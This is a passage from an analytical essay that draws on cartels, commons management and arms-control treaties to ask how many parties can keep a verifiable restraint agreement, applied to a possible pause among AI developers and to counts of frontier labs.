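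An official called a watermaster has since monitored the pumping and published an annual report showing how much each party took. The parties were several hundred organisations with little in common except the aquifer and the courts. For them, the reports replaced what villagers learn by living next to one another, and provided the separate, public evidence about every member that a large group needs to target sanctions.

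Local rules can break down without such backing, as they did in a Mexican fishery. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, followed fishermen in the Gulf of California who set up their own marine reserves in 2002. The fishermen monitored the reserves and enforced the rules themselves, and shellfish soon became more abundant. News of this spread along the coast and attracted poachers from elsewhere. The fishermen had no authority over the outsiders and little help from higher levels of government. Once the poaching began, local compliance also collapsed.

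The fishermen's success had made cheating more profitable for people who had never joined. A pause in AI could likewise make continued development more profitable for developers outside it. In the West Basin, a court could force the last hold-outs to comply. American courts could similarly back an agreement among American developers, but no court has that power over both American and Chinese developers.

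## Cartels: restraint among firms that can cheat in secret

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to limit output, divide a market or keep prices high. All of them profit from the agreement, but each could profit more by secretly selling extra at a slightly lower price. A firm that suspects a partner of cheating usually can't sue, because American and European law bans nearly all such agreements. Even the international cartels that were legal before the Second World War signed contracts that no court would enforce. American and Chinese AI developers would be in a similar position.

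Cartels harm their customers. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes a cartel that raised the American price of graphite electrodes, which steel mills use to melt scrap, by more than half between 1992 and 1997. Governments are right to break up cartels, but the methods that sustain them might also sustain useful agreements.

### Telling a cheat from bad luck

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, took it as a fact that "collusion is impossible for many firms" and tried to explain why. When sellers negotiate privately with buyers, a firm can't see its rivals' prices. It sees only which customers it has lost, and they may have left for reasons other than a rival's secret price cut. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a gambler who suspects a loaded die. If he would normally lose 30% of rounds, losing 20 out of 50 proves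 little, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is hard to put down to luck.

Stigler calculated how much business a secret price-cutter could take before its rivals grew suspicious. Suppose each firm has ten customers on average, 90% of them normally stay, and a firm suspects a rival only when its own losses and that rival's gains are both well above normal. With two sellers, a price-cutter can raise its sales by 9.5% without arousing suspicion. With five, it can take a little from each of its four rivals and gain 34%. The figure is 49% with ten sellers and 68% with twenty.

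These figures assume that each firm keeps its evidence to itself. If nine of the ten firms pool their records, the tenth can gain only about 29%. Stigler warned that pooling has limits, because one of the firms supplying records may be the one cheating. Even so, much of the difficulty of having many firms in this model comes from scattered evidence, which a shared record can partly fix.

Stigler thought the best arrangement was to fix each firm's market share, inspect its output, and redistribute the gains of any firm that exceeded its share. American firms could rarely risk this because it left evidence for prosecutors.

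Stigler's own evidence on how the number of firms affects prices was weak. Among 345 radio stations in four Midwestern states, advertising rates were only about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, and even that difference could have been due to chance.

### How long cartels last and what ends them

Many economists concluded from Stigler's argument that cartels would soon collapse. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed the evidence and found that cartels lasted between 3.7 and 10 years on average, depending on the sample. Many broke up within a year, while others lasted for decades. For comparison, about 60% of new American firms leave their industry within five years.

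These averages probably overstate how long cartels last, because many of the samples come from prosecutions. Suppose half of all cartels would last one year and half would last ten if left alone, and the authorities have a 10% chance each year of discovering any cartel still running. They would catch 10% of the short-lived cartels and 65% of the long-lived ones, so about 87% of the convicted cartels would be long-lived. The record is therefore evidence that firms sometimes restrain themselves for years, but we can't use it to estimate how often an attempt succeeds.

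In four large samples of international cartels, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24% and 59% of the cartels. Case studies can separate the two causes. Of the 50 cartel episodes that Levenstein and Suslow collected from such studies, cheating ended only three, while failures to agree on terms ended about a quarter and new competitors ended just over a third.

Outsiders can quickly defeat an agreement even when its members cooperate. In the vitamin B6 market, Chinese producers outside the cartel raised their share of the world market from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members gave up (Levenstein and Suslow, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, 2010). An agreement among today's AI developers to hold back would face the same danger if others could catch up that fast.

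Rapid change also makes terms harder to agree on. A study of 151 British industries by George Symeonidis, which Levenstein and Suslow review, found that firms colluded most often in markets with moderate growth. Very fast growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers. AI's rapid change and fast growth therefore make a lasting agreement difficult, however many developers there are.

### Large cartels and their trade associations

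The case studies show no simple link between the number of members and how long a cartel lasted.

| Cartel | Members | Average length of an episode | Longest episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rayon | 2 | 8 years | 8 years |
| Railroads, American Midwest | 3–4 | 1.7 years | 2 years |
| Cement | 4 | 40 years | 40 years |
| Railroads, American South | 15 | 5 years | 8 years |
| Electrical equipment | 40 | 8 years | 8 years |
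| Beer, Sweden | 23–193 | 29 years | 50 years |
| Tea | 349 | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| Beer, United States | 550–780 | 9 years | 9 years |

A cartel's duration alone can be a misleading measure of its success. The American brewers had price wars in every year of the study, so their cartel was mostly nominal. Scholars also tend to study cartels with long or eventful histories.

Larger samples also leave unclear whether the number of members affects how long a cartel lasts. In Richard Posner's 1970 study of American prosecutions, 52% of the 79 cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of the 28 larger ones. If three fewer of the larger cartels had lasted that long, the gap would have almost disappeared. Another American study found that larger cartels lasted longer, while other researchers found no clear effect or that larger cartels ended sooner.

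Prosecution may distort the comparison in both directions. Large cartels may be easier to catch, and two or three firms may keep prices high without meeting, leaving no cartel to study.

Levenstein and Suslow found that, in the case studies and among recent international cartels, an industry association or a government helped to run the agreement whenever there were many members. Connor (2011) reports that cartels with third-party support had 15.5 members on average, while those with no known support had 4.7.

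This fits Stigler's argument, because an association can collect evidence that no single firm has. It doesn't prove that associations make large cartels possible, since associations may be more common in industries with many firms. But the Swedish brewers' history also suggests that associations help. Their early agreements failed partly because their association had no way to check compliance. During the 1890s they gave it salaried officials and powers of control, and the cartel they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years.

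### Reporting, checking and compensating

The five largest makers of citric acid, an ingredient in food and cleaning products, ran a cartel from early 1991 to mid-1995. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels*, describe how it worked:

1. The members set each firm's market share from its average sales over the previous three years. The shares ranged from 32% for Haarmann and Reimer to 5% for Cerestar.
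2. Every month each firm reported its sales to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche, one of the five, who compiled the figures and telephoned the results to the others.
3. Independent Swiss auditors checked the reports.
4. A firm that exceeded its share in one year had to buy citric acid the next year from the firms that had fallen short. In November 1991 the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer should buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

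Actual production stayed very close to the plan. Through the purchases, firms that had oversold gave up their gains to the firms that had lost sales. These were the kind of targeted transfers that theorists recommend when signals are noisy. Harrington and Skrzypacz had shown in *Collusion Under Monitoring of Sales* that such compensation can sustain an agreement in a class of markets where punishing everyone equally cannot.

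Compensation among firms can make undercutting unprofitable if the payments are large enough. Suppose each of five firms pays 10 cents for every pound it sells, split equally among the other four. A firm that takes a one-pound sale from a rival pays 10 cents and loses the 2.5 cents it would have received from the rival's sale, so taking the sale costs it 12.5 cents.

The payment also gives firms a reason to hide sales. In a similar cartel for lysine, a feed additive, Ajinomoto concealed 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors even though one of its own employees compiled the monthly figures. Auditors can check a reported sale against its invoice, but they can't use invoices to prove that a firm made no other sales. AI developers would have the same difficulty proving that they had not carried out a secret training run.

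In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, the cartel deters hidden sales by becoming more likely to collapse when total reported sales are low. Weak demand can also lower the total, so this deterrent works only if demand is fairly steady. In the simplest version of the model, patient firms report honestly if average demand is more than (n − 1)/n of the highest possible demand, where n is the number of firms. That threshold is 50% with two firms, 80% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

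The condition becomes harder to meet as a cartel grows because each member has a smaller share of future profits to lose, while hiding a sale saves it about as much as before. Adding members therefore weakens the scheme through the one part that still relies on collective punishment. This limit applies to firms that rely on one another's unverified reports. Inspectors who could find hidden sales would reduce the need to threaten collective punishment.

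Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study compared 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. About 80% of them exchanged information to monitor one another. A third had a compensation scheme, and those cartels were significantly less likely to break up. The 19% that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse without the authorities' intervention. Retaliation may have been a symptom of trouble as much as a cause, since a cartel with no disputes has no reason to retaliate. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that successful cartels keep order through price wars, as they do in Green and Porter's model.

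The same study is a rare field test of how patience affects cartels. Changes in market interest rates had no apparent effect, but a cartel was more likely to fail if one of its members was close to bankruptcy. The least patient member seems to matter most, which puts large groups at a disadvantage because they are more likely to include a firm in trouble.

Compensation, like graduated sanctions, works better for small breaches than for a single decisive one. A firm that oversells by 1,000 tons can buy 1,000 tons back, but a developer that gained a decisive lead could not return it.

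### Hearing the accused

Regular communication can partly replace a fixed formula for dividing orders. American electrical equipment makers who fixed prices in the 1950s used a timetable for switchgear, with a different firm winning the orders every two weeks. For turbine generators, a single order could supply a year's sales, so no timetable worked and the firms had to keep in regular contact. Frontier training runs are more like turbine orders because they are few and each matters a great deal.

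American sugar refiners set up a standing forum, the Sugar Institute, in the late 1920s. Levenstein and Suslow summarise a 2001 study of it by David Genesove and Wallace Mullin. The refiners met weekly. A firm accused of breaking the rules could defend itself at the Institute by disputing the facts or arguing that its conduct was not a violation. The refiners adjusted the agreement as conditions changed and added rules when members found new ways to cheat. Over time their decisions built up a body of principles, much as court rulings do.

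Some refiners did cheat, but outside the South the others ignored or matched a violation without returning to all-out competition. Their meetings helped a whole industry keep cooperating, as regular chats helped pairs in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, where players who could explain a bad signal were slower to stop cooperating.

The sugar industry's cartels had between 8 and 19 participants, roughly as many as a restraint agreement among leading AI developers might need. But the refiners sold a simple product and broke their rules in small ways. A hearing can establish whether a discount was a disguised price cut and still leave time to respond. A hearing would help less if an accused AI developer could finish a forbidden training run during it.

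### Seven thousand syrup producers

The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers is far larger than any of these cartels. It has government approval and organises more than 7,000 producers, who account for over 90% of Canada's maple syrup. Sugaya and Wolitzky, drawing on accounts from 2016 and 2018, report that it monitors each member's sales. It can have the sugar shacks of producers who break its rules searched and their syrup impounded. These producers can also face fines and legal action, and eventually lose their farms.

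These are all targeted sanctions, which in theory keep working as a group grows. The federation's size is therefore evidence against the claim that thousands of parties cannot keep to a limit.

It does not show that thousands of parties can do so voluntarily. The citric acid producers had to persuade one another to pay compensation, while the federation, like the water producers of the West Basin, has legal authority behind it. An agreement between American and Chinese developers would lack that authority.

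## Treaties: restraint among states that can cheat in secret

Unlike Quebec's syrup producers, states that sign a treaty have no legal authority above them, and any of them can turn inspectors away. Some treaties have still held for decades among nearly all countries, but a small group of whaling nations failed to keep theirs.

| Agreement | Parties | Able to cheat on a scale that matters | What others could see | Penalty | Result |
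| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | 198 | Roughly two dozen countries that had made CFCs | Worldwide emissions; their source only near a monitoring station | Trade bans on non-members; possible loss of aid | CFC production almost ended; one large breach, later reversed |
| Whaling convention (1946), as it stood around 1960 | Fewer than 20 | Five with Antarctic fleets | Whatever each fleet reported | None in practice | The Soviet Union hid about a third of its catch |
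| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nearly 190 | Dozens | Very little | Complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | Dozens, of which eight declared stockpiles | Declared sites, through inspectors | Loss of voting rights, trade limits, referral to the UN | All declared stockpiles destroyed; several breaches |
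| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | About 190 | Perhaps 40 | Declared nuclear material, and test explosions | Sanctions, occasionally force | Nine nuclear-armed states, where 15 or 20 had seemed likely by 1975 |

### The gas that nobody admitted making

Every country in the world has signed the Montreal Protocol (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). Most never made the chemicals it restricts, so the agreement depended on a much smaller group of producers. Members may not trade in these chemicals with non-members, and a Multilateral Fund helps developing countries pay for substitutes.

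One of the chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Developed countries had to stop making it by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but the leak should shrink each year as the foam empties. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the amount in the atmosphere fell by about 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They calculated that emissions had risen from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

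Innocent causes could not fully explain the slowdown, which left unreported new production as the explanation. Changes in high-altitude winds affect how fast the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, and Montzka and colleagues concluded that these might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But when they simulated the atmosphere with constant emissions, they could not reproduce the widening gap in CFC-11 levels they had measured between the northern and southern hemispheres. Demolishing old buildings also releases CFC-11, but to explain the figures, the share of stored gas escaping each year would have had to double in 15 years, and emissions in the United States, which has many such buildings, were falling.

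The same measurements gave a first clue to where the emissions came from. Each autumn, air from Asia reaches the observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Researchers then traced 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, using stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which are close enough to detect individual plumes.

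Even that did not identify a single factory. The campaign group EIA identified some by talking to people in the industry, and 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. Traders said most of China's foam makers used it, because it was cheaper and worked better.

China described its response in UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials destroyed three hidden factories in 2018 and 2019, one of them behind a seafood workshop. In 2018 they inspected 1,172 companies and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11. They also began monitoring carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material, at the 16 enterprises that produce it as a by-product, with inspectors on site every day and meters on the production lines. Chemical companies set up a fund that pays informants up to 500,000 yuan, about twice the average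 fine.

By 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the increase. Eastern China accounted for roughly 60% of the fall, though with a wide margin of error. Enforcement probably caused much of the fall, but the raids alone can't have. All the CFC-11 in the three factories, plus everything their raw material could have made, comes to about 264 tonnes, or one week of the extra emissions. Other producers must have stopped because they feared being next, or because the inspectors had cut off their raw material. Nobody has fully identified where the rest of the increase came from.

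The worldwide total led to culprits only because other people could narrow it down with nearby stations, wind models, undercover conversations and portable gas detectors. Finding them took more than five years from the start of the increase. With the rates used earlier for a fairly stable relationship (r = 0.1 and h = 0.2), a five-year delay gives a δ of 0.22, which can deter cheating only if g is below 0.29. With the rates for a fast-moving AI industry, detection this slow would deter almost no cheating.

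The other parties also avoided collective punishment, and no country announced that it would start making CFCs again. The members pressed China, and China acted against its own companies, much as the irrigation associations in the Philippines deal with their own farmers. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, the members included the Multilateral Fund in their review of how to respond to illegal production, which made financial penalties possible.

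A similar discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, has lasted longer. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common refrigerant. EFCTC's *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025), an industry group's summary of the official findings, puts emissions in 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes above what countries reported, about the same gap as in 2022. China had reported large cuts, but researchers using the station on Jeju have traced almost half of the gap for 2015–2019 to eastern China. Nobody has established who is responsible for the rest. Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* explains that the monitoring network has no stations near enough to measure emissions from India, Russia or much of China. How to respond to the gap was among the more contentious subjects at the members' meeting in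 November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

More monitoring stations would help, and they are cheap by the standards of treaties. *Atmospheric Monitoring of Substances Controlled under the Montreal Protocol* (Mylona, 2025) lists ten locations that would fill the main gaps. A station that analyses air on site costs $1.1 million to $2.4 million over its first five years, so ten would cost at most about $24 million. Seven years after the CFC-11 discovery, the protocol's members were still evaluating sites and looking for long-term funding. The existing network relies heavily on American agencies facing budget cuts, and IISD reports that several countries warned in 2025 against leaving the work to "just one country".

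### Whaling inspectors who worked for the whalers

Around 1960 only five countries sent factory ships to hunt whales in the Antarctic: Norway, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and the Soviet Union. Their small number was not enough to secure restraint, even with a treaty, a commission that set catch limits, and at least two inspectors on every factory ship.

But each government appointed and paid the inspectors on its own ships. Soviet crews earned bonuses for exceeding production targets, and Soviet officials sent the whaling commission invented figures. The biologists Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later reconstructed the real catch from secret reports that former Soviet scientists had saved. Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of the official record. In the southern hemisphere they took more than 48,000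 humpbacks and reported fewer than 3,000. They killed more than half of those humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961.

Other countries saw humpbacks almost vanish from the coasts of Australia and New Zealand, where the whaling stations closed. But the legal limits were themselves too high, so a shortage of whales did not prove that anybody had cheated, just as a low price does not prove cheating in Green and Porter's cartel. The cheating became public only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

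In 1972, after years of discussion, the whaling countries began placing observers from other countries on their ships, and large-scale Soviet falsification of catches mostly stopped. This is better evidence that monitoring works than a comparison of two different treaties would be, because the treaty and the main whaling nations stayed the same. The evidence is still imperfect, because the most valuable species were already scarce by 1972, which left less to gain by cheating, and because the observers on Soviet ships came largely from Japan, whose own whalers had falsified some catches.

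### Two bans on poison, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped draft the treaty and, soon after signing it, set up a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The network eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected the cause, but the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat, and outsiders could not check. Western governments learned the size of the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989.

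The Chemical Weapons Convention came two decades later and created an inspectorate in The Hague. Members declare their stocks and relevant factories, which inspectors visit, and any member can demand a search of an undeclared site at short notice. Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling about 72,000 tonnes, and inspectors verified the destruction of the last of them in 2023.

Inspectors did less well with chemical weapons that countries did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but went on using chemical weapons. The inspectorate eventually attributed several attacks to the Syrian air force, and the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had not declared the nerve agent that poisoned a former spy in England in 2018. No member has ever used its right to demand a short-notice search.

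The treaty with inspections has the better record, but the two treaties differ in other ways too. The Cold War ended between them, and the countries with the largest chemical arsenals had come to see those weapons as dangerous and of little military use. A chemical ban is also easier to verify, because a chemical arsenal means storing thousands of tonnes of material, while a biological weapon can start from a vial. That may be why the chemical treaty got inspectors.

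### Counting bombs that nobody built

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that the world might have ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa also built a small arsenal but dismantled it, so ten countries have made their own nuclear weapons, although perhaps 40 could have.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of their nuclear material and checks those accounts with visits, seals and cameras. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb. For unused material that could go straight into a weapon, it tries to detect the loss of that much within a month. The aim is to detect the loss before a state can turn the material into a weapon, which could take only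 weeks.

The agency can do this only for material it knows about. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections. North Korea's programme was detected, but no penalty that other countries were willing to impose stopped it. Inspectors found inconsistencies in its accounts in 1992, it openly left the treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

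It is hard to say how much of the difference between nine and twenty is due to safeguards. Kennedy was describing what might happen without an agreement, so his forecast may have been about right or far too high. West Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection, which reduced their need for a bomb, and the United States pressed several allies to stop. Countries that sold nuclear equipment agreed to restrict exports, so a would-be nuclear power had few places to buy it.

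Test explosions are easier to detect than stolen plutonium. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which they could detect from outside. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections to tell small explosions from earthquakes; the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. By the time a ban on all tests opened for signature in 1996, its members were building a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton.

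The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, though countries mostly stopped testing anyway. It requires ratification by 44 named countries, and by 2025 nine of those ratifications were missing. A minimum-participation clause that names the countries gives each of them a veto.

### When an inspection is also a spying trip

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even honest parties often have good reason to refuse better monitoring. An inspection that shows whether a military base holds forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base.

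In one model, a state might arm in secret and another state monitors it. For a deal to hold, monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state complies. It must also not reveal so much that the second state would rather use the information to attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal.

A small example shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose the inspected state gains 6 from cheating if it goes undetected and loses 4 if inspectors catch it. It then complies when the chance of detection is at least 60%. Suppose also that keeping the deal is worth 5 more to the inspecting state than a conflict fought without inside information. Inspections that detect all cheating would reveal secrets worth 7 to it in a conflict, and the value of the secrets revealed falls in proportion to the detection rate. The inspecting state then keeps the deal as long as the detection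 rate is at most 71%, so any rate between 60% and 71% satisfies both states. If the secrets were worth 10, it would keep the deal only up to 50%, and no level of inspection would satisfy both.

Coe and Vaynman apply this to Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors at the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and at the office in charge of his personal security. The same office was in charge of concealing the weapons, and the palaces were big enough to hold weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and their suspicion contributed to the 2003 invasion.

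Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. A factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only intrusive inspections would have shown whether it had. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few supplies its forces had. The five main naval powers kept their battleship limits for over a decade. Antarctic whaling involved the same number of parties, but violations there were far harder to see.

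In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, two states could always make a deal, however fast one of them could arm. With good enough monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one. In the earlier breakout model, no amount of patience was enough to sustain a deal because the breakout could stay secret. Coe and Vaynman's result assumes that holding back does not make the other side less able to respond, but in Gan's model of a pause, the time available for a response shrinks as computing power grows.

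How much transparency conflicts with security depends partly on how negotiators design the inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed searching any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept the same searches at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead gave inspectors access to one production site, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. In the talks on long-range missiles, satellites avoided the problem altogether because they required no access to the sites. A trusted third party could also inspect and report only yes or no, though a rival can undermine trust in that party, as happened with Iraq.

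Coe and Vaynman argue that the American survey team that searched Iraq after the invasion proved that the country had no weapons, which some scholars had doubted any inspection could do. But the team had an occupying army behind it, so its success also shows how much access certainty can require.

A different objection is that states' aims matter more than inspections. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because America wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, considers why adversaries negotiate at all before considering enforcement. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that governments have pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage together, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty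 limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a state seeking superiority should prefer to get it without paying for an arms race, and that a rival's intentions don't matter if monitoring is good enough.

I find this reply convincing for battleships but less so for a technology that might give its owner permanent control. A state that expects to win the race outright has little reason to accept today's balance at a lower price. War on the Rocks raises the same doubt about AI.

 

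### What separates the successes from the failures

The number of signatories explains very little of this record. The two weapons bans have almost the same membership but very different histories, and the whaling convention failed with fewer than 20 members.

The number of parties able to cheat is a somewhat better predictor of compliance, because it determines how many places inspectors have to watch. The Montreal Protocol would have been much harder to enforce if every country had made CFCs, and China found it easier to watch 16 sources of raw material than thousands of foam makers. But five whaling fleets kept their agreement less well than some 40 countries capable of building a nuclear bomb kept theirs.

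The quality of monitoring fits these cases best, if it means evidence about a particular party from someone who doesn't work for that party. The whaling inspectors were not independent, and about half of the gap found by the HFC-23 measurements still has no known source. Even good evidence was not enough against North Korea or Syria, because the other members had no penalty that was strong enough and that they were willing to impose.

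This pattern comes from five treaties that also differ in many other ways. If each treaty counts as either a success or a failure, an irrelevant yes-or-no feature has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five results. Someone who checked 20 such features would have a 47% chance of finding at least one that matched all five. The treaties are also famous ones, not a random sample, and calling the nuclear treaty a success is a judgement.

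Governments also choose how much monitoring to accept. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, saying it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats. If states accept inspectors mainly where they have few secrets and little wish to cheat, well-monitored treaties would succeed more often even if the inspectors made no difference. The settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so such refusals are probably common.

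## AI developers: how many there are and what outsiders can observe

The treaties suggest that the number of signatories matters less than how many parties could cheat and what the others would see. For AI, as few as two governments or as many as thousands of organisations could cheat, depending on what an agreement restricts.

### Counting developers

Three companies are clearly at the frontier. *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, ranked models in October on an index that combines many tests (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place, and Google's best model was close behind.

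Counting by compute gives five developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds SpaceX's AI division and Meta, and estimates how much compute each developer was using in December 2025, measured in multiples of the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
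| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The developers within a year of the frontier are mostly Chinese. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that China's open-weight models were four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model trails by six or seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Ahmed wrote in November 2026 that the gap could be as much as nine months as American restrictions tighten (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

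Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to China's six leading AI firms, while Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, refers to 13 top Chinese labs. Adding the five American companies gives 11 to 18, though some of the 13 may be more than a year behind. An older count is similar, with 12 developers of public models that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 as trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). There were 33 such models, and Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 also met the threshold.

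Perhaps a dozen companies have released large open-weight models, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, but fewer have released strong recent ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) singles out GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot, as capable of much of the work that customers buy from Anthropic. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models private, so the number of companies releasing strong open models may fall.

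Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations able to adapt an open-weight model, but there must be thousands. As Brookings notes, developers around the world can easily download such models, adapt them and run them on their own computers.

### The number depends on the promise

| What an agreement restrains | Who could break it |
| --- | --- |
| Advancing the frontier | 3 to 5 companies |
| Training models within a year of the frontier | Roughly 10 to 20 companies |
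| Releasing powerful open-weight models | Perhaps a dozen companies |
| Training any model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Probably hundreds of organisations |
| Adapting an open-weight model | Thousands of organisations, and many individuals |
| Allowing frontier training on national territory | 2 governments, for now |

A limit of 10²³ FLOP would cover many organisations because training at that level can cost as little as hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026). But Poleg, who maintains a dashboard of Epoch's data, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models.

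The number of models above a compute limit also depends on whether the limit is fixed or rises with the largest training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It expected only 11 models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run.

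The 33 models in the earlier count came from 12 developers, an average of nearly three each. At that ratio, 235 models would mean about 85 developers, and 11 would mean four. This conversion is rough, and Epoch's scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Still, an agreement with a fixed limit would have to cover many more developers each year, unlike one whose limit rose with the frontier.

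A rising limit is enough only if the danger comes from the most advanced systems of the day. If a certain level of ability is dangerous no matter when a developer reaches it, the agreement needs a fixed limit and has to keep working as the number of developers grows.

### What adds developers and what keeps them out

As costs fall, more developers can reach any given level of AI ability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

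Followers can also learn from the leaders through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic attributes the small gap between Chinese and American models to talent, large-scale distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants tighter controls, so it stands to gain if others accept this explanation.

But compute alone would suggest a larger gap. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.6-fold a year, so having a seventh as much would put China roughly 15 months behind, not four to nine. Distillation, more efficient training, and the large share of American chips that serve customers instead of training models could each explain part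 of the difference.

If distillation matters this much, trailing developers depend on the leaders' progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

Organisations that could never have paid to train a model can still get its abilities if its weights are released or stolen. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM 5.3 hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model like this one can keep it, whatever its developer later promises.

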